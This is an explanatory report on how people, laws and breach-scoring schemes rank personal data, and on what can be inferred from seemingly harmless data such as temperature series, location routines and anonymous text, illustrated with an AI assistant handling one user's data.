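Martin and Nissenbaum (2020), in *What Is It About Location?*, studied how the meaning of a place affects people's views of being tracked in public. Their main study surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,500 Americans. Some vignettes named a place, such as a medical clinic, a liquor store, a voting site or the National Mall in Washington, where people hold protests. Some also stated what the tracker could work out, such as whether the person had a chronic illness. A follow-up with 300 people compared vignettes that mentioned only "location"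 with ones naming a meaningful place. People responded far more to places than to GPS coordinates. The length of tracking stopped mattering once a vignette stated what the tracker could learn, which suggests that people dislike long tracking mainly because it reveals more.

Their pilot study of 1,200 people found only a small benefit from making a location less precise. Ratings for "location" and "GPS" were practically the same. A street address was about 6 points more acceptable and a city about 8 points, on a 200-point scale. By contrast, a postcode seemed much less sensitive than GPS in the German survey by Schomakers and colleagues.

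Awasthi and colleagues did find a benefit. Replacing an exact home location with a wider area raised the odds ratio from 0.90 to 1.55. Blurring may help when it hides something meaningful, which could explain the mixed results. If the employer's wellness app asks where Nadia is, "at a clinic in the city centre" is less precise than her coordinates, but it still reveals that she is at a clinic, which is the detail she is most likely to mind sharing.

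### Chatbot conversations: the contrary evidence

The strongest evidence against the importance of recipient and purpose comes from a study of the kind of data AI companies hold. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 300 Americans who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Each respondent judged 30 vignettes in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations.

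The vignettes varied seven details:

- the recipient, such as a hospital, an insurer, a government agency or a big technology company
- the recipient's country (the United States, China or the European Union)
- the purpose, such as personalising adverts, assessing mental health or fighting terrorism
- which conversations the recipient got, such as those about health, work or relationships
- whether anyone had asked for the user's consent or told them about the data collection
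- whether the conversations were anonymous
- whether they still contained identifying details

Participants rated how appropriate each use was and how much it would concern them. The average appropriateness rating was 37.6 out of 100. It was 4.2 points lower when users were not told about the collection than when they were asked for consent in advance. Leaving in identifying details lowered it by 2.0 points, and failing to anonymise the conversations lowered it by 1.4. Lack of notice and identifying details also increased concern, while the effect of anonymity on concern narrowly missed statistical significance.

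Recipient, purpose, topic and country had no detectable effect on either rating. Every recipient scored within 1.3 points of the hospital, although the researchers had expected people to worry more about insurers, technology companies and foreign recipients. Conversations about health scored about the same as a user's whole conversation history.

Tran and colleagues conclude that people judge chatbot data by familiar procedural safeguards, but their figures support a narrower conclusion about consent. Ratings fell when users were not told about the collection. Telling users without asking them scored only 0.4 points lower than asking, a difference too small to detect.

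The effects of the three safeguards add up to only about 7.5 points out of 100. A scenario with all three, in which a hospital received the conversations to improve users' experience with AI, still scored about 41, below the neutral midpoint of 50.

### Why recipient and purpose had no effect

The 9,000 ratings were enough to detect a large average effect, because the margin of error for each recipient was only about two points either way. Tran and colleagues offer two explanations: people may object to the sharing of chatbot data whoever gets it, or they may care about distinctions that the vignettes didn't include.

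The design probably explains much of the result. The survey software chose recipients and purposes independently, so a scenario could have a hospital fighting terrorism or an insurer creating a public dataset for AI research. The researchers then estimated the average effect of each detail without testing whether particular recipients and purposes belonged together. In Martin and Nissenbaum's study, the average rating across the four recipients with ordinary uses is +1 for health information and −3 for purchasing habits. Those averages alone would make data type seem irrelevant, although it changed the rating for the clothing store by 86 points.

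The vignettes also lacked the most obviously appropriate flows, such as sending a conversation about symptoms to the user's own doctor for treatment. Most of the purposes served companies, researchers or governments, and if people object to all of these, switching between them will not change the ratings much.

Fatigue may have contributed. Participants read 30 similar one-paragraph vignettes with seven changing details, and the median time for the entire survey was 17.5 minutes, or at most 35 seconds per vignette. But Martin and Shilton found clear effects with 40 vignettes per person, so fatigue is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

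Other answers from the same 300 people show that they did care about purpose. Their average willingness to let companies use their chatbot history was 48 out of 100 for improving search results, but 27 for making their social media posts more popular. This 21-point difference is far larger than any effect in the vignettes. The two questions also differ in which service uses the data, but the result would be hard to explain if people cared about neither recipient nor purpose.

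Participants were fairly willing to let a chatbot use their chat history in return for more personalised answers (63 out of 100), but not their search history (35), their device (21) or their email (17). Offering a premium subscription worth $200 a month barely changed these ratings. This suggests that many people would not give an assistant as much access as Nadia's has.

Tran and colleagues also asked participants to rate 14 data types as "not sensitive", "sensitive" or "highly sensitive", without specifying a recipient or purpose. Almost everyone (98%) rated social security numbers as highly sensitive, compared with 68% for the state of their health and 65% for their location over time. For chatbot conversations, 22% chose "highly sensitive" and 60% "sensitive", about the same as for browsing history. Political views and media preferences ranked near the bottom. Participants rated chatbot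 conversations as more sensitive than emails, which is surprising because about half of Pew's respondents had called the content of emails "very sensitive".

Despite these ratings, 47% of participants had asked ChatGPT for health or wellness advice, over a third had discussed personal finances with it, and 27% had used it for mental health support. On average, they doubted that their conversations would stay private. Tran and colleagues see a gap between what people say about privacy and what they do. Martin and Nissenbaum would dispute this reading, since they argue that such gaps arise when surveys leave out the context. Someone can ask a chatbot about a rash and object to the company passing that question to an insurer without contradicting themselves, because these are different information flows.

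### How much does the data type explain?

As in the survey by Lee and colleagues, which detail affects the ratings most depends on how widely researchers vary each one. Emami-Naeini and colleagues compared very different data types and found that data type explained the most variation in ratings. In the study by Awasthi and colleagues, which covered only location data, the recipient had the largest effect.

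Martin and Nissenbaum's figures pair the same recipients with different data types, which makes it possible to estimate roughly how much each matters. Among the eight averages for ordinary uses in the table above, data type alone accounts for less than 1% of the variation and recipient alone for about a quarter. The remaining three quarters depends on the combination, meaning whether the recipient has a use for that information. These proportions understate the importance of data type, because health and shopping have such different natural recipients. Social security numbers, which few of these recipients need, would probably score badly with almost all of them. The calculation also ignores differences between individuals.

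Data type is therefore most useful as a guide when an assistant doesn't know who is asking or why. A stranger asking for someone's bank details deserves more suspicion than one asking for their height. Once the recipient and purpose are clear, the ranking can mislead. If Nadia's assistant always guarded her location closely, it would hesitate to tell the taxi firm where to collect her.

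## How do laws and official standards rank data types?

Most laws rank data by type because legislators have to write the rules before anyone knows who will ask for which data, but the order varies between laws. European law leaves location and bank details off its list of specially protected types, while American rules treat precise location as highly sensitive. Two official schemes assign numbers to data types, and their rankings also differ, partly because they are designed to prevent different harms.

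### The two tiers of European law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since May 2018, protects all personal data but gives special category data a second layer of protection. *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits organisations from processing data about a person's:

- racial or ethnic origin
- political opinions
- religious or philosophical beliefs
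- trade union membership
- genetics
- biometrics, when used to identify the person
- health
- sex life or sexual orientation

"Processing" covers almost anything an organisation can do with data, including storing it and sending it to someone else.

In practice, the prohibition means an organisation needs a stronger justification. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists ten exceptions, including explicit consent, health care, legal claims, and "vital interests", which covers emergencies. For ordinary personal data, weaker reasons are enough. A taxi firm may use Nadia's location because it needs to know where she is to provide the ride she booked. Even if the firm needed her medical history for the ride, it would normally have to get her explicit consent to use it.

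Precise location, bank details, passwords and government identity numbers are in the lower tier, although people consistently rate most of them as highly sensitive. German respondents rated political affiliation "rather not sensitive", but political opinions are in the upper tier. The upper tier mostly lists traits for which people have suffered discrimination or persecution, and singles out little of the data that thieves and stalkers want.

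### Ordinary data that reveals something on the list

Data that isn't on a list of protected types can still reveal something that is. The main ruling on such data is *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), usually known as case C-184/20. It comes from the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU), which decides how national courts should interpret EU law.

Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online. The declarations named any spouse, cohabitee or partner. A name by itself isn't special category data, but a partner's name often shows whether someone is gay or straight. A man who had failed to file a declaration challenged the commission's decision against him, and the Lithuanian court asked whether publishing such names counted as processing special category data.

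The judges concluded that publishing data that could indirectly disclose someone's sexual orientation is processing of special category data. Article 9 of the GDPR covers data "revealing" political opinions or ethnic origin, but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" could be read as requiring a more direct link. The judges rejected this distinction because the GDPR's own definition of health data includes the word "reveal", and because a narrow reading would undermine the law's purpose of ensuring a high level of protection.

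The formal answer covers only published data and sexual orientation, but the reasoning also applies to the rest of the list. The reasoning sets no minimum for how likely or reliable the inference must be. If a taxi drops Nadia at a cancer clinic, the destination could reveal something about her health, so on a literal reading the taxi firm would need an Article 9 exception to record it.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

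The European Commission has tried to change parts of the GDPR through the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. An early draft would have largely reversed C-184/20 by giving special protection only to data that "directly reveals" a special category. According to Digital Watch's *The future of EU data protection under the Omnibus Package*, a record of visits to a health clinic would have lost its special status, while an explicit statement such as "I am Muslim" would have kept it.

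The Commission dropped this change before publishing its proposal on 19 November 2025 (Brandstätter, 2025, *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched*). The chair of the European Data Protection Board said she was "quite relieved" (Newman, 2025, *EDPB chair relieved changes to sensitive data scope dropped from GDPR amendments*).

The proposal would instead add two exceptions to Article 9, one for checking a person's identity with biometrics and one for developing and operating AI systems. The data protection authorities welcomed the biometric exception but wanted improvements to the AI one, according to Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update*. In comments to the Council of the EU, Latvia objected that the AI exception would favour one technology in a law meant to be technology-neutral.

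The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb objects to a different part, arguing that the text would let companies assume that their interest in using personal data for AI outweighs people's rights, without asking for consent.

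In early December 2026, the Council had yet to agree a final text with the European Parliament, so the existing Article 9 and the ruling in C-184/20 still applied. Neither proposed exception would settle whom an assistant should tell about Nadia's health, because one concerns identity checks and the other concerns how companies may use data when developing and operating AI systems.

### American laws that list location

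Several American states treat precise location as sensitive. The California Consumer Privacy Act, as voters amended it in 2020, defines precise location as device data that places someone within a circle with a radius of 1,850 feet (564 metres), an area of almost exactly one square kilometre. Virginia's law uses a radius of 1,750 feet.

California's list also includes social security numbers, bank account details combined with a password or access code, and the contents of emails and text messages sent to someone other than the business. It covers much of what people rate as most sensitive. However, California mostly gives consumers a right to limit how businesses use this data, whereas Article 9 prohibits processing the data it covers unless an exception applies.

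A distance threshold is easy to apply, but it does not reflect what the place reveals. In California, an exact position on a motorway counts as precise, but a district of two square kilometres does not, even if it consists mainly of a large hospital.

### The US bulk data rule

In 2025 the US Justice Department introduced a rule to stop China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela from acquiring large amounts of data about Americans (eCFR, *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data*, 2025). It covers transactions with those countries and with companies and people linked to them. The rule applies only to "bulk" data, and the threshold for bulk depends on the data type. The lower the threshold, the fewer people's data a company can supply before the rule applies.

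| Data type | The rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
| Other large-scale biological data, such as a person's proteins | 1,000 people |
| Biometric identifiers, such as fingerprints | 1,000 people |
| Precise location (within 1,000 metres) | 1,000 devices |
| Health data | 10,000 people |
| Financial data | 10,000 people |
| Names, identity numbers and other identifiers, when linked together | 100,000 people |

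The totals cover twelve months of dealings between the same two parties, so a company can't avoid the rule by sending the data in small batches. Anonymised and encrypted data counts too.

These thresholds amount to an official ranking of data types. Health data includes "vital signs", so the threshold for temperature readings is 10,000 people, while the threshold for location data is 1,000 devices. The rule is therefore about ten times stricter about location, which matches the order that surveys suggest.

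But the rule is also stricter about location than about diagnoses and bank accounts, which Americans rated as more sensitive in the survey by Lee and colleagues. Social security numbers, near the top of every American survey, are in the group with the highest threshold. This is probably because the rule is about national security. A hostile government could use location data to find out where soldiers live and which officials visit a secret site, while bank details are more useful to a thief.

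The categories are also very broad. Height, exercise logs, allergies, psychiatric treatment and sexual health all count as health data and have the same threshold. Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025) notes that the rule's definitions are much broader than those in state privacy laws. For example, location data accurate to 800 metres is precise under the federal rule but not in California.

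Whether the rule applies can depend on how data is combined and described, as well as on its type. If a dataset combines several types, the lowest relevant threshold applies to the whole set. A social security number isn't a covered identifier on its own, but it becomes one when linked to a name. A list of home addresses is covered if it's labelled as belonging to military officers in one Maryland county, but not if it's labelled as belonging to fans of a television programme.

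In one of the rule's examples, a chatbot trained on Americans' health data can reproduce that data when prompted. If its developer knowingly sells chatbot access to a parent company in one of the six countries, that counts as selling the health data, even if nobody has extracted any yet.

### ENISA's formula for data breaches

ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, took a different approach in a scoring method that it developed with experts from the Greek and German data protection authorities. ENISA's *Recommendations for a methodology of the assessment of severity* (2013) is meant to help organisations judge how badly a data breach could affect people. The formula is:

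**Severity = context score × ease of identification + circumstances**

The context score runs from 1 to 4 and depends first on the type of data. Simple data such as contact details starts at 1, behavioural data such as location at 2, financial data at 3, and sensitive data such as health at 4. The organisation then raises or lowers the score according to what the data reveals in the particular case.

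Ease of identification runs from 0.25, when it is extremely difficult to work out whom the data describes, to 1, when it is obvious. The circumstances add points, for example if the data spread widely or someone meant harm. A total below 2 is low severity, 2 to just under 3 is medium, 3 to just under 4 is high, and 4 or more is very high.

Suppose Nadia's assistant emails one of her locations to the wrong person, along with her full name, email address and date of birth. Location data has a starting score of 2. Ease of identification scores 1 because those details identify her, and sending the data to a known recipient adds 0.25. The severity is 2 × 1 + 0.25 = 2.25, which is medium.

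ENISA gives no example for body temperature, but a temperature reading is health data, so it starts at 4. Without adjustment, the result would be 4 × 1 + 0.25 = 4.25. That score is in the "very high" level, which ENISA illustrates with consequences such as long-term illness and death. This is absurd for a single thermometer reading.

The adjustment for context is meant to prevent this. ENISA lowers the score from 4 to 1 for a medical certificate that says only that someone is in good health, and a normal temperature seems comparable. A reading of 39°C shows that Nadia is ill but not why. That resembles ENISA's example of a record showing that someone had blood tests in an emergency department, which scores 2.

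| Data sent to the wrong person | Context score | Ease of identification | Circumstances | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One location, with Nadia's details | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 (medium) |
| One location, with a code that only the sender can link to her | 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 (low) |
| A year of her movements, with her details | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 3.25 (high) |
| A normal temperature, with her details | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 (low) |
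| A temperature of 39°C, with her details | 2 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 (medium) |

So a single location and a single fever reading get the same score, even though health data starts two points higher. Other people could reasonably choose different context scores, and a one-point change can move any of the named examples into another band.

ENISA warns that its scores are not a general ranking of data types and that any type can score anywhere from 1 to 4. A list of customers' names and postal addresses scores 1 if it comes from a flower shop, 2 from an investment bank and 3 from an adult bookshop. A password's score depends on what it unlocks, so a password for an online music shop scores 1 and one for online banking scores 4. Surveys usually group all passwords into a single, highly sensitive type.

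The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, adapted the method but adds the three scores (ICO, *PDB assessment methodology*). This makes a large difference when nobody can tell whom the data describes. Adding ENISA's scores would give the coded location in the table 2.5 instead of 0.75. Multiplication seems better here, since a location nobody can connect to Nadia is unlikely to hurt her.

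The method has a serious weakness for an assistant, because it can underrate a disclosure to one dangerous person. In ENISA's examples, a disclosure to known recipients adds 0.25 and a disclosure to an unknown number of people adds 0.5. That makes sense for a company that has lost a customer database. But if Nadia has a violent former partner, sending that person her address could be far worse than posting it on an obscure website. The organisation could raise the context score, but only if it knew about the former partner.

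### Should the law protect categories at all?

In *Data Is What Data Does* (2024), the American privacy scholar Daniel Solove calls lists of sensitive data "a dead end". He agrees that some data needs more protection than other data, but argues that the type of data is the wrong basis for deciding which data needs it.

Part of the objection is that the lists are arbitrary, with no coherent theory of what belongs on them. The laws and standards above give this some support. The European list includes trade union membership but not bank details, while the US bulk data rule has a category for bank details but not for union membership. These differences could reflect different purposes. It is harder to explain why a single list should protect union membership but not a bankruptcy, when either could lead to someone losing a job.

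Solove's other main objection is that the categories have no clear boundaries. Organisations can often infer sensitive facts from ordinary data, and many laws also protect ordinary data that allows such inferences. Nearly all personal data could then count as sensitive, and most organisations would be breaking the law. C-184/20 makes this a practical concern in Europe. Solove would instead make protection proportionate to the harm and risk from collecting, using or passing on the data.

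The best-known defence of the categories is an earlier article by the legal scholar Paul Ohm, *Sensitive Information* (2015). Ohm defines sensitive information as information that can be used to harm people, and favours adding types such as precise location to the lists. On this view, categories are a practical way to regulate harm, and he and Solove disagree mostly about whether the categories do this well.

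Category-based rules are predictable. A company can check a list before it collects anything, and a regulator can enforce the list without proving that anyone was hurt. This matters because people often can't tell that a disclosure harmed them. Someone who doesn't get a job interview will rarely find out that the employer had seen their medical records. A harm-based rule also requires someone to estimate the harm, often the company that wants to use the data.

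Defenders can also argue that fixed lists protect minorities. British respondents rated religion and ethnic origin among the least sensitive types of data, but an average rating is a poor measure of the risks to a small religious group. This is a good reason not to base the law on surveys, but a weaker argument against Solove, because a harm-based law could account for serious harm to a few people.

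Solove seems right that data type alone can't show whether a disclosure is wrong, but there is a strong enforcement case for using categories. The objection that they end up covering nearly all personal data is more serious when a category triggers a prohibition than when it only triggers a closer look.

### Which points carry over to an assistant?

An assistant is in a better position than a legislator to apply Solove's approach, because it usually knows who is asking and often knows why. It can see that the clinic has an appointment with Nadia and that the wellness app doesn't. But it can also misjudge a request, and neither Nadia nor the company that runs the assistant can check every message. A short fixed list of sensitive data types is therefore still useful as a reason to be more careful. The assistant should disclose a listed type only when it has a positive reason to, such as a task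 that requires it.

No existing list covers enough types of data for this purpose. An assistant that relied on Article 9 would give no special protection to bank details, passwords or Nadia's exact location, and one that relied on the US bulk data rule would overlook her religion and politics. Combining the lists would cover all of these, but it would also flag too many disclosures for the assistant to ask Nadia about each one without annoying her.

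Article 9 makes an exception for explicit consent, which has to be for "one or more specified purposes". This suggests that an assistant should ask Nadia about a particular disclosure and not rely on a general permission she gave when she set it up. The article also allows EU or national law to specify cases in which a person's consent isn't enough, which is the legal equivalent of refusing rather than deferring. The exception for vital interests would cover sending Nadia's medical details to an ambulance crew while she was unconscious.

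The numbers in these schemes are less useful to an assistant. The American thresholds are set in thousands of people, so they can't be applied to one person's data, and ENISA designed its scores for breaches, where the disclosure is already a mistake. But both schemes treat data as more sensitive when there is more of it or when it is combined with other data, and an assistant should too.

The principle behind C-184/20 also applies to assistants, but only in a weaker form. If an assistant treated every fact that could reveal something sensitive as sensitive itself, it would have to ask before ordering Nadia's groceries. The US bulk data rule has a narrower test for when identifiers are linked, which considers only the data and descriptions that the parties exchange. This is too narrow for an assistant because recipients often have other information. Nadia's manager knows that she called in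 sick, so he could infer more than a stranger could from her location near a hospital. A better test is what the particular recipient could easily work out, given what they probably know. By that test, the assistant can give the taxi firm the clinic's address, which it needs to drive her there, but shouldn't give her manager even the name of the street.

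## What can be inferred from data that people rate as harmless?

Data that people rate as harmless can reveal illness, pregnancy, religion, a home address or the name of an anonymous writer. Someone can infer such undisclosed facts from a single revealing value, a series of similar values over time, or several sources combined. An assistant has to recognise all three kinds of inference to judge what a recipient could easily work out.

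### One value that gives away another

A proxy is a piece of data that accompanies another fact so often that people can guess the fact from the data. The recipient knows what sort of person the data usually describes and concludes that the person in question fits that description.

The reliability of an inference from seemingly harmless data depends on how many other people would produce the same data. *What is Sensitive About (Sensitive) Data?* (Gómez Ortega, Bourgeois and Kortuem, 2023) analysed requests that 22 people had made to Google Assistant and donated for research. One request moved a reminder for a blood pressure pill to 8 a.m. Another asked for the name of the wheel for praying the rosary. The reminder almost certainly means that someone in the household takes blood pressure medication, but the rosary question could come from a Catholic or from someone doing a crossword.

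A few words of ordinary text can also reveal a personal detail that the writer doesn't state. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) includes an invented comment whose writer says that, after turning 30, "folks respected me driving them around more". A language model can infer from this that the writer drives a taxi.

### Body temperature, night after night

A single temperature reading shows whether someone has a fever and very little else. A series of readings can show when a woman ovulates, because the hormone progesterone raises resting body temperature after ovulation. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a rise of 0.3 to 0.7°C in *The diagnostic accuracy of wearable digital technology in detecting fertility window*. *Basal Temperature Measurement Using a Multi-Sensor Armband in Australian Young Women* gives a range of 0.2 to 0.5°C and reports that the rise lasts until the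 next period.

A single reading can't reveal a shift this small, because temperature also varies widely over the day. People who track ovulation with a thermometer therefore have to take their temperature at the same time every morning, and several missed days can hide the shift, as *Novel Methodology for Identifying the Occurrence of Ovulation* explains. A watch that measures temperature every night avoids most of these problems.

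Made-up numbers show why a series of readings matters more than a single one. Suppose Nadia's readings typically vary at random by 0.2°C (one standard deviation) from night to night. A reading at least 0.3°C above her average would then occur by chance about one night in 15, so it means almost nothing. But if ten nights in a row averaged 0.3°C more than the ten before, chance would be a very poor explanation, because it would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand tries.

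Real devices are less reliable than this suggests. Shi and colleagues combined 13 studies of wearable devices, most of which relied on temperature alone. The devices identified the fertile days with 88% accuracy, compared with 75% for thermometer readings that people took themselves. They were about 90% accurate at placing ovulation within two days, but only 56% for the exact day. They did worse for people with irregular cycles, and the researchers rate the quality of the evidence as very low.

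*The Accuracy of Wrist Skin Temperature in Detecting Ovulation*, which covers 193 menstrual cycles, reports one of the weaker results. Wrist temperature shifted in 62% of the cycles with ovulation, but also in 74% of the small number without it. When the wrist data showed a shift, the wearer had ovulated 86% of the time. Because 88% of all the cycles included ovulation, always guessing "yes" would have been right slightly more often. Reading temperature charts by eye is also unreliable. According to *Reclaiming fertility awareness methods to inform timed intercourse for HIV serodiscordant couples*, trained health professionals reading the same thermometer charts agreed on the first day of the rise only 38.5% of the time.

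Early pregnancy may be easier to spot, because temperature keeps climbing when it would normally fall. Grant and Smarr (2022), in *Feasibility of continuous distal body temperature for passive, early pregnancy detection*, looked back at finger temperature data from 30 people who had become pregnant. Comparing each night's peak with the wearer's previous 17 days made the rise stand out across the group on day 6 after conception instead of day 8. Individual temperatures became unusually high a median of 5.5 days after the sex that led to conception, while positive pregnancy tests came after a median of 14.5 days. In 29 of the 30 cases, a temperature alert would have come before the positive test.

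However, everyone in this study was pregnant, so it can't show how often the method would wrongly flag someone as pregnant, for example when they have flu. The signal may also fade, since *Changes in Heart Rate, Heart Rate Variability, Breathing Rate, and Skin Temperature* reports that wrist temperature at night stayed fairly stable through pregnancy.

Now suppose the employer's wellness app asks Nadia's assistant for last night's temperature every morning. No single answer reveals more than a fever. After two or three months, the app has enough readings to estimate her menstrual cycle, and a long run of high temperatures might suggest a pregnancy before she has taken a test. The guess could easily be wrong, but she may not want her employer to be able to make it.

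### Where someone keeps going

A recipient can make similar inferences from location data without any medical knowledge. A single position shows where Nadia is now, but a week of positions shows where she spends her nights, probably her home, and her weekday mornings, probably her workplace. A recipient who knows this routine can also notice when she departs from it.

Repetition also makes a proxy more reliable. Someone who enters a church once might be there for a wedding or a concert, but someone who goes every Sunday is probably a Christian. One trip to a hospital could be a visit to a friend, while trips to its cancer clinic every third Tuesday suggest cancer treatment.

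Requests to a voice assistant can reveal someone's routine even without coordinates. Gómez Ortega and colleagues point out that if someone often asks how long it takes to reach an address, the dates of the requests can show that they go there every Monday. Requests to switch smart lights on and off show when they are at home, and one participant worried that burglars could use this information.

### Facts that fit together

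Combining data sources can identify people in a dataset that contains no names. Zip code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of Americans, a classic result cited in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026).

Eighty years of birth dates and two genders make about 58,000 combinations, and the average zip code area has only about 10,000 residents, so most people have a combination that no one else in their area shares. To learn someone's name, the recipient also needs a second list that contains names and the same three facts, such as a membership register, and has to find the matching row. Location is even more distinctive. Lermen and colleagues cite earlier research in which four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of people in a mobile phone dataset.

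Combining data can also reveal a new fact about someone whose name the recipient already knows. Forstmann and colleagues give the example of a pressure sensor in a bed, which shows that someone is in it, and a heart rate monitor, which shows that their heart is beating fast. Together, the two could show that the person is having sex.

Opinions about films, which few people would call sensitive, can be enough to link two profiles to the same person, and linking gets easier as the person mentions more films. Lermen and colleagues took nearly 10,000 people who discussed films in more than one Reddit forum, split each person's activity into two profiles, and tested whether language models could match the profiles using only opinions about films. They set the system to answer only when it was confident enough to be right 90% of the time. It matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in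 both profiles and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

### What language models can work out from text and photos

Such matching used to require organised data or a patient investigator. Lermen and colleagues gave an AI agent with web access summaries of what 338 people had posted on Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing names, links and other direct identifiers. The agent correctly named 67% of them, and when it gave an answer, it was right 90% of the time. It cost one to four dollars per person. These people had all linked their accounts to their LinkedIn pages, so they weren't trying to hide, and most anonymous accounts would be harder to identify.

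More recent models can sometimes recognise a writer without searching. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single text with no web access and no list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a machine learning conference. Nobody had published the reviews or their authors' names, so the model must have relied on what it had learned about these researchers elsewhere.

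How well a model can identify someone from a new Reddit comment depends heavily on how much that person has already posted. Fable 5.2 gave the right username for 31% of comments overall. The figure was 2% for people who had posted nothing else in the same forum over the previous year, and 69% for those with more than 500 posts there.

When the model put its confidence at 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time, so someone who acted only on those answers would seldom accuse the wrong person. Disguising the writing style helped only partly. Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy fell from 17% to 10% when Desai and colleagues had another model rewrite the Reddit comments. Removing Nadia's name from something she wrote is therefore weak protection if she has written a lot in public, but it is probably adequate against this kind of recognition if she hasn't.

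Models are less dependable at inferring personal traits such as age. In the case study *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six frontier models misjudged an author's age, and their confidence poorly predicted their accuracy. Model size doesn't reliably predict ability either. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models generally infer traits better than smaller ones from the same family, but that a 12-billion-parameter model from one family beat a 14-billion-parameter model from another.

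Photos can reveal where someone took them, even without location data attached. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tested GeoCLIP, a program built to estimate where photos were taken. GeoCLIP placed 37% of photos within 25 km of the right spot, 90% within 200 km and 98.5% within 750 km. This is usually enough to identify the country and sometimes the city, but not the house.

### Do people see it coming?

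People mostly can't tell which personal traits an AI model could infer from a text, although many accept the general idea that such inferences are possible. Wang and colleagues showed each of 240 American adults four short texts and asked which of eight traits, such as income or place of birth, an AI model could infer. In 48% of cases, participants spotted the trait that the text gave away, compared with 40% for random answers. They did best with location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst with occupation, at 21%. They also saw risks that weren't there, so telling people to be more careful could just make them nervous about the wrong details.

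The participants then tried to rewrite the texts so that a model could no longer infer the trait. They succeeded 28% of the time, and ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time. Finding every clue is the hard part. In a comment about the ghost of an executed king in Munich's Residenz palace, ChatGPT replaced the palace's name with "a famous palace" but kept the monarch and the ornate halls, which still pointed to Munich. One participant changed the palace to a "local ghost story spot" haunted by an executed man, and the model could no longer infer the city. An assistant that minimises data by replacing one word with a vaguer one can also leave other clues in the text.

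In their survey about home and body sensors, Forstmann and colleagues also asked people how strongly they agreed that simple measurements can reveal a lot about someone's life. Average agreement was about 7.2 out of 9. People who agreed more strongly were also more worried about others seeing their data, especially companies and public bodies.

The researchers had told a random half of the participants what each sensor could reveal, for example that bathroom humidity and temperature can show when someone is showering. This made them only slightly more worried about who could see the data (p = 0.04). It had no detectable effect on how much they thought data could reveal, perhaps because most already believed it could reveal a lot. The link between belief and worry may therefore be partly due to temperament, with wary people scoring high on both. Warning users about inference seems unlikely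 to change many of their minds.

People also give inconsistent answers about sharing raw data and sharing what it reveals. Schneegass, Poguntke and Machulla (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Information Representation on Willingness to Share Information*, asked 248 people how willing they were to share readings from wearable sensors, and how willing to share facts that software can derive from them. The table shows average willingness on a scale from 1 to 7.

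| Sensor | Raw readings | Derived fact | Derived fact's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerometer (movement) | 3.38 | Step count | 4.00 |
| Accelerometer (movement) | 3.38 | Location | 3.16 |
| Accelerometer (movement) | 3.38 | Sleep quality | 3.12 |
| Heart rate | 3.22 | Health status | 2.92 |
| Heart rate | 3.22 | Life expectancy | 2.70 |
| Skin temperature | 3.01 | Training intensity | 3.81 |

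Anyone who shares raw readings also shares everything that software can derive from them, so it makes little sense to guard sleep quality more closely than accelerometer data. The differences in willingness to share are small, and some respondents may have assumed that nobody would analyse the readings. Still, respondents were more willing to share flattering facts than raw data, and less willing to share unflattering ones, which suggests that they were judging the data by its label. The survey gave training intensity as what skin temperature reveals, and didn't mention ovulation or pregnancy.

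Singh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding factors behind IoT privacy*, found something similar when they asked 162 Americans about devices in their bedrooms. With a camera, seeing a sample picture and reading a list of possible inferences affected people's comfort about equally. With radio-based sensors, whose output means nothing to most people, the list affected their comfort much more than the sample data did. An assistant that asks Nadia to approve "wrist temperature data" without telling her what can be inferred from it leaves out the more useful information.

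Gómez Ortega and colleagues interviewed 17 of the Google Assistant users who had donated recordings. They played participants single requests from their own recordings, then showed them charts of their habits and discussed what someone could infer. Participants rated sensitivity from +2 (not sensitive at all) to −2 (completely sensitive). The average rating was 0.79 for an everyday request, −0.25 for patterns over time, and −0.58 for inferences. One man compared his data to a PIN, saying he would give anyone one digit but not all four.

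Sixteen of the 17 participants had what the researchers call a "tipping point", when data that had seemed innocuous began to feel sensitive or intimate. Eight reached it when the interview turned to patterns and inferences. The others reached it earlier, for example when they heard a recording of their own voice or noticed private details in a single request. The sample is very small and includes only people willing to donate their recordings, and building up from single requests to inferences may have encouraged concern. But the participants were judging data from their own lives, so the results are more persuasive than ratings of invented texts.

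### What an assistant has to keep track of

What a recipient learns from an item depends on what the recipient already holds, including everything the assistant has sent before.

| Item requested | What the recipient already has | What the answer could add |
|---|---|---|
| Last night's temperature | Nothing | Whether Nadia has a fever |
| Last night's temperature | Readings from the past 60 nights | Her cycle, and possibly a pregnancy |
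| Date of birth | An unnamed record with her zip code and gender | Enough to single her out |

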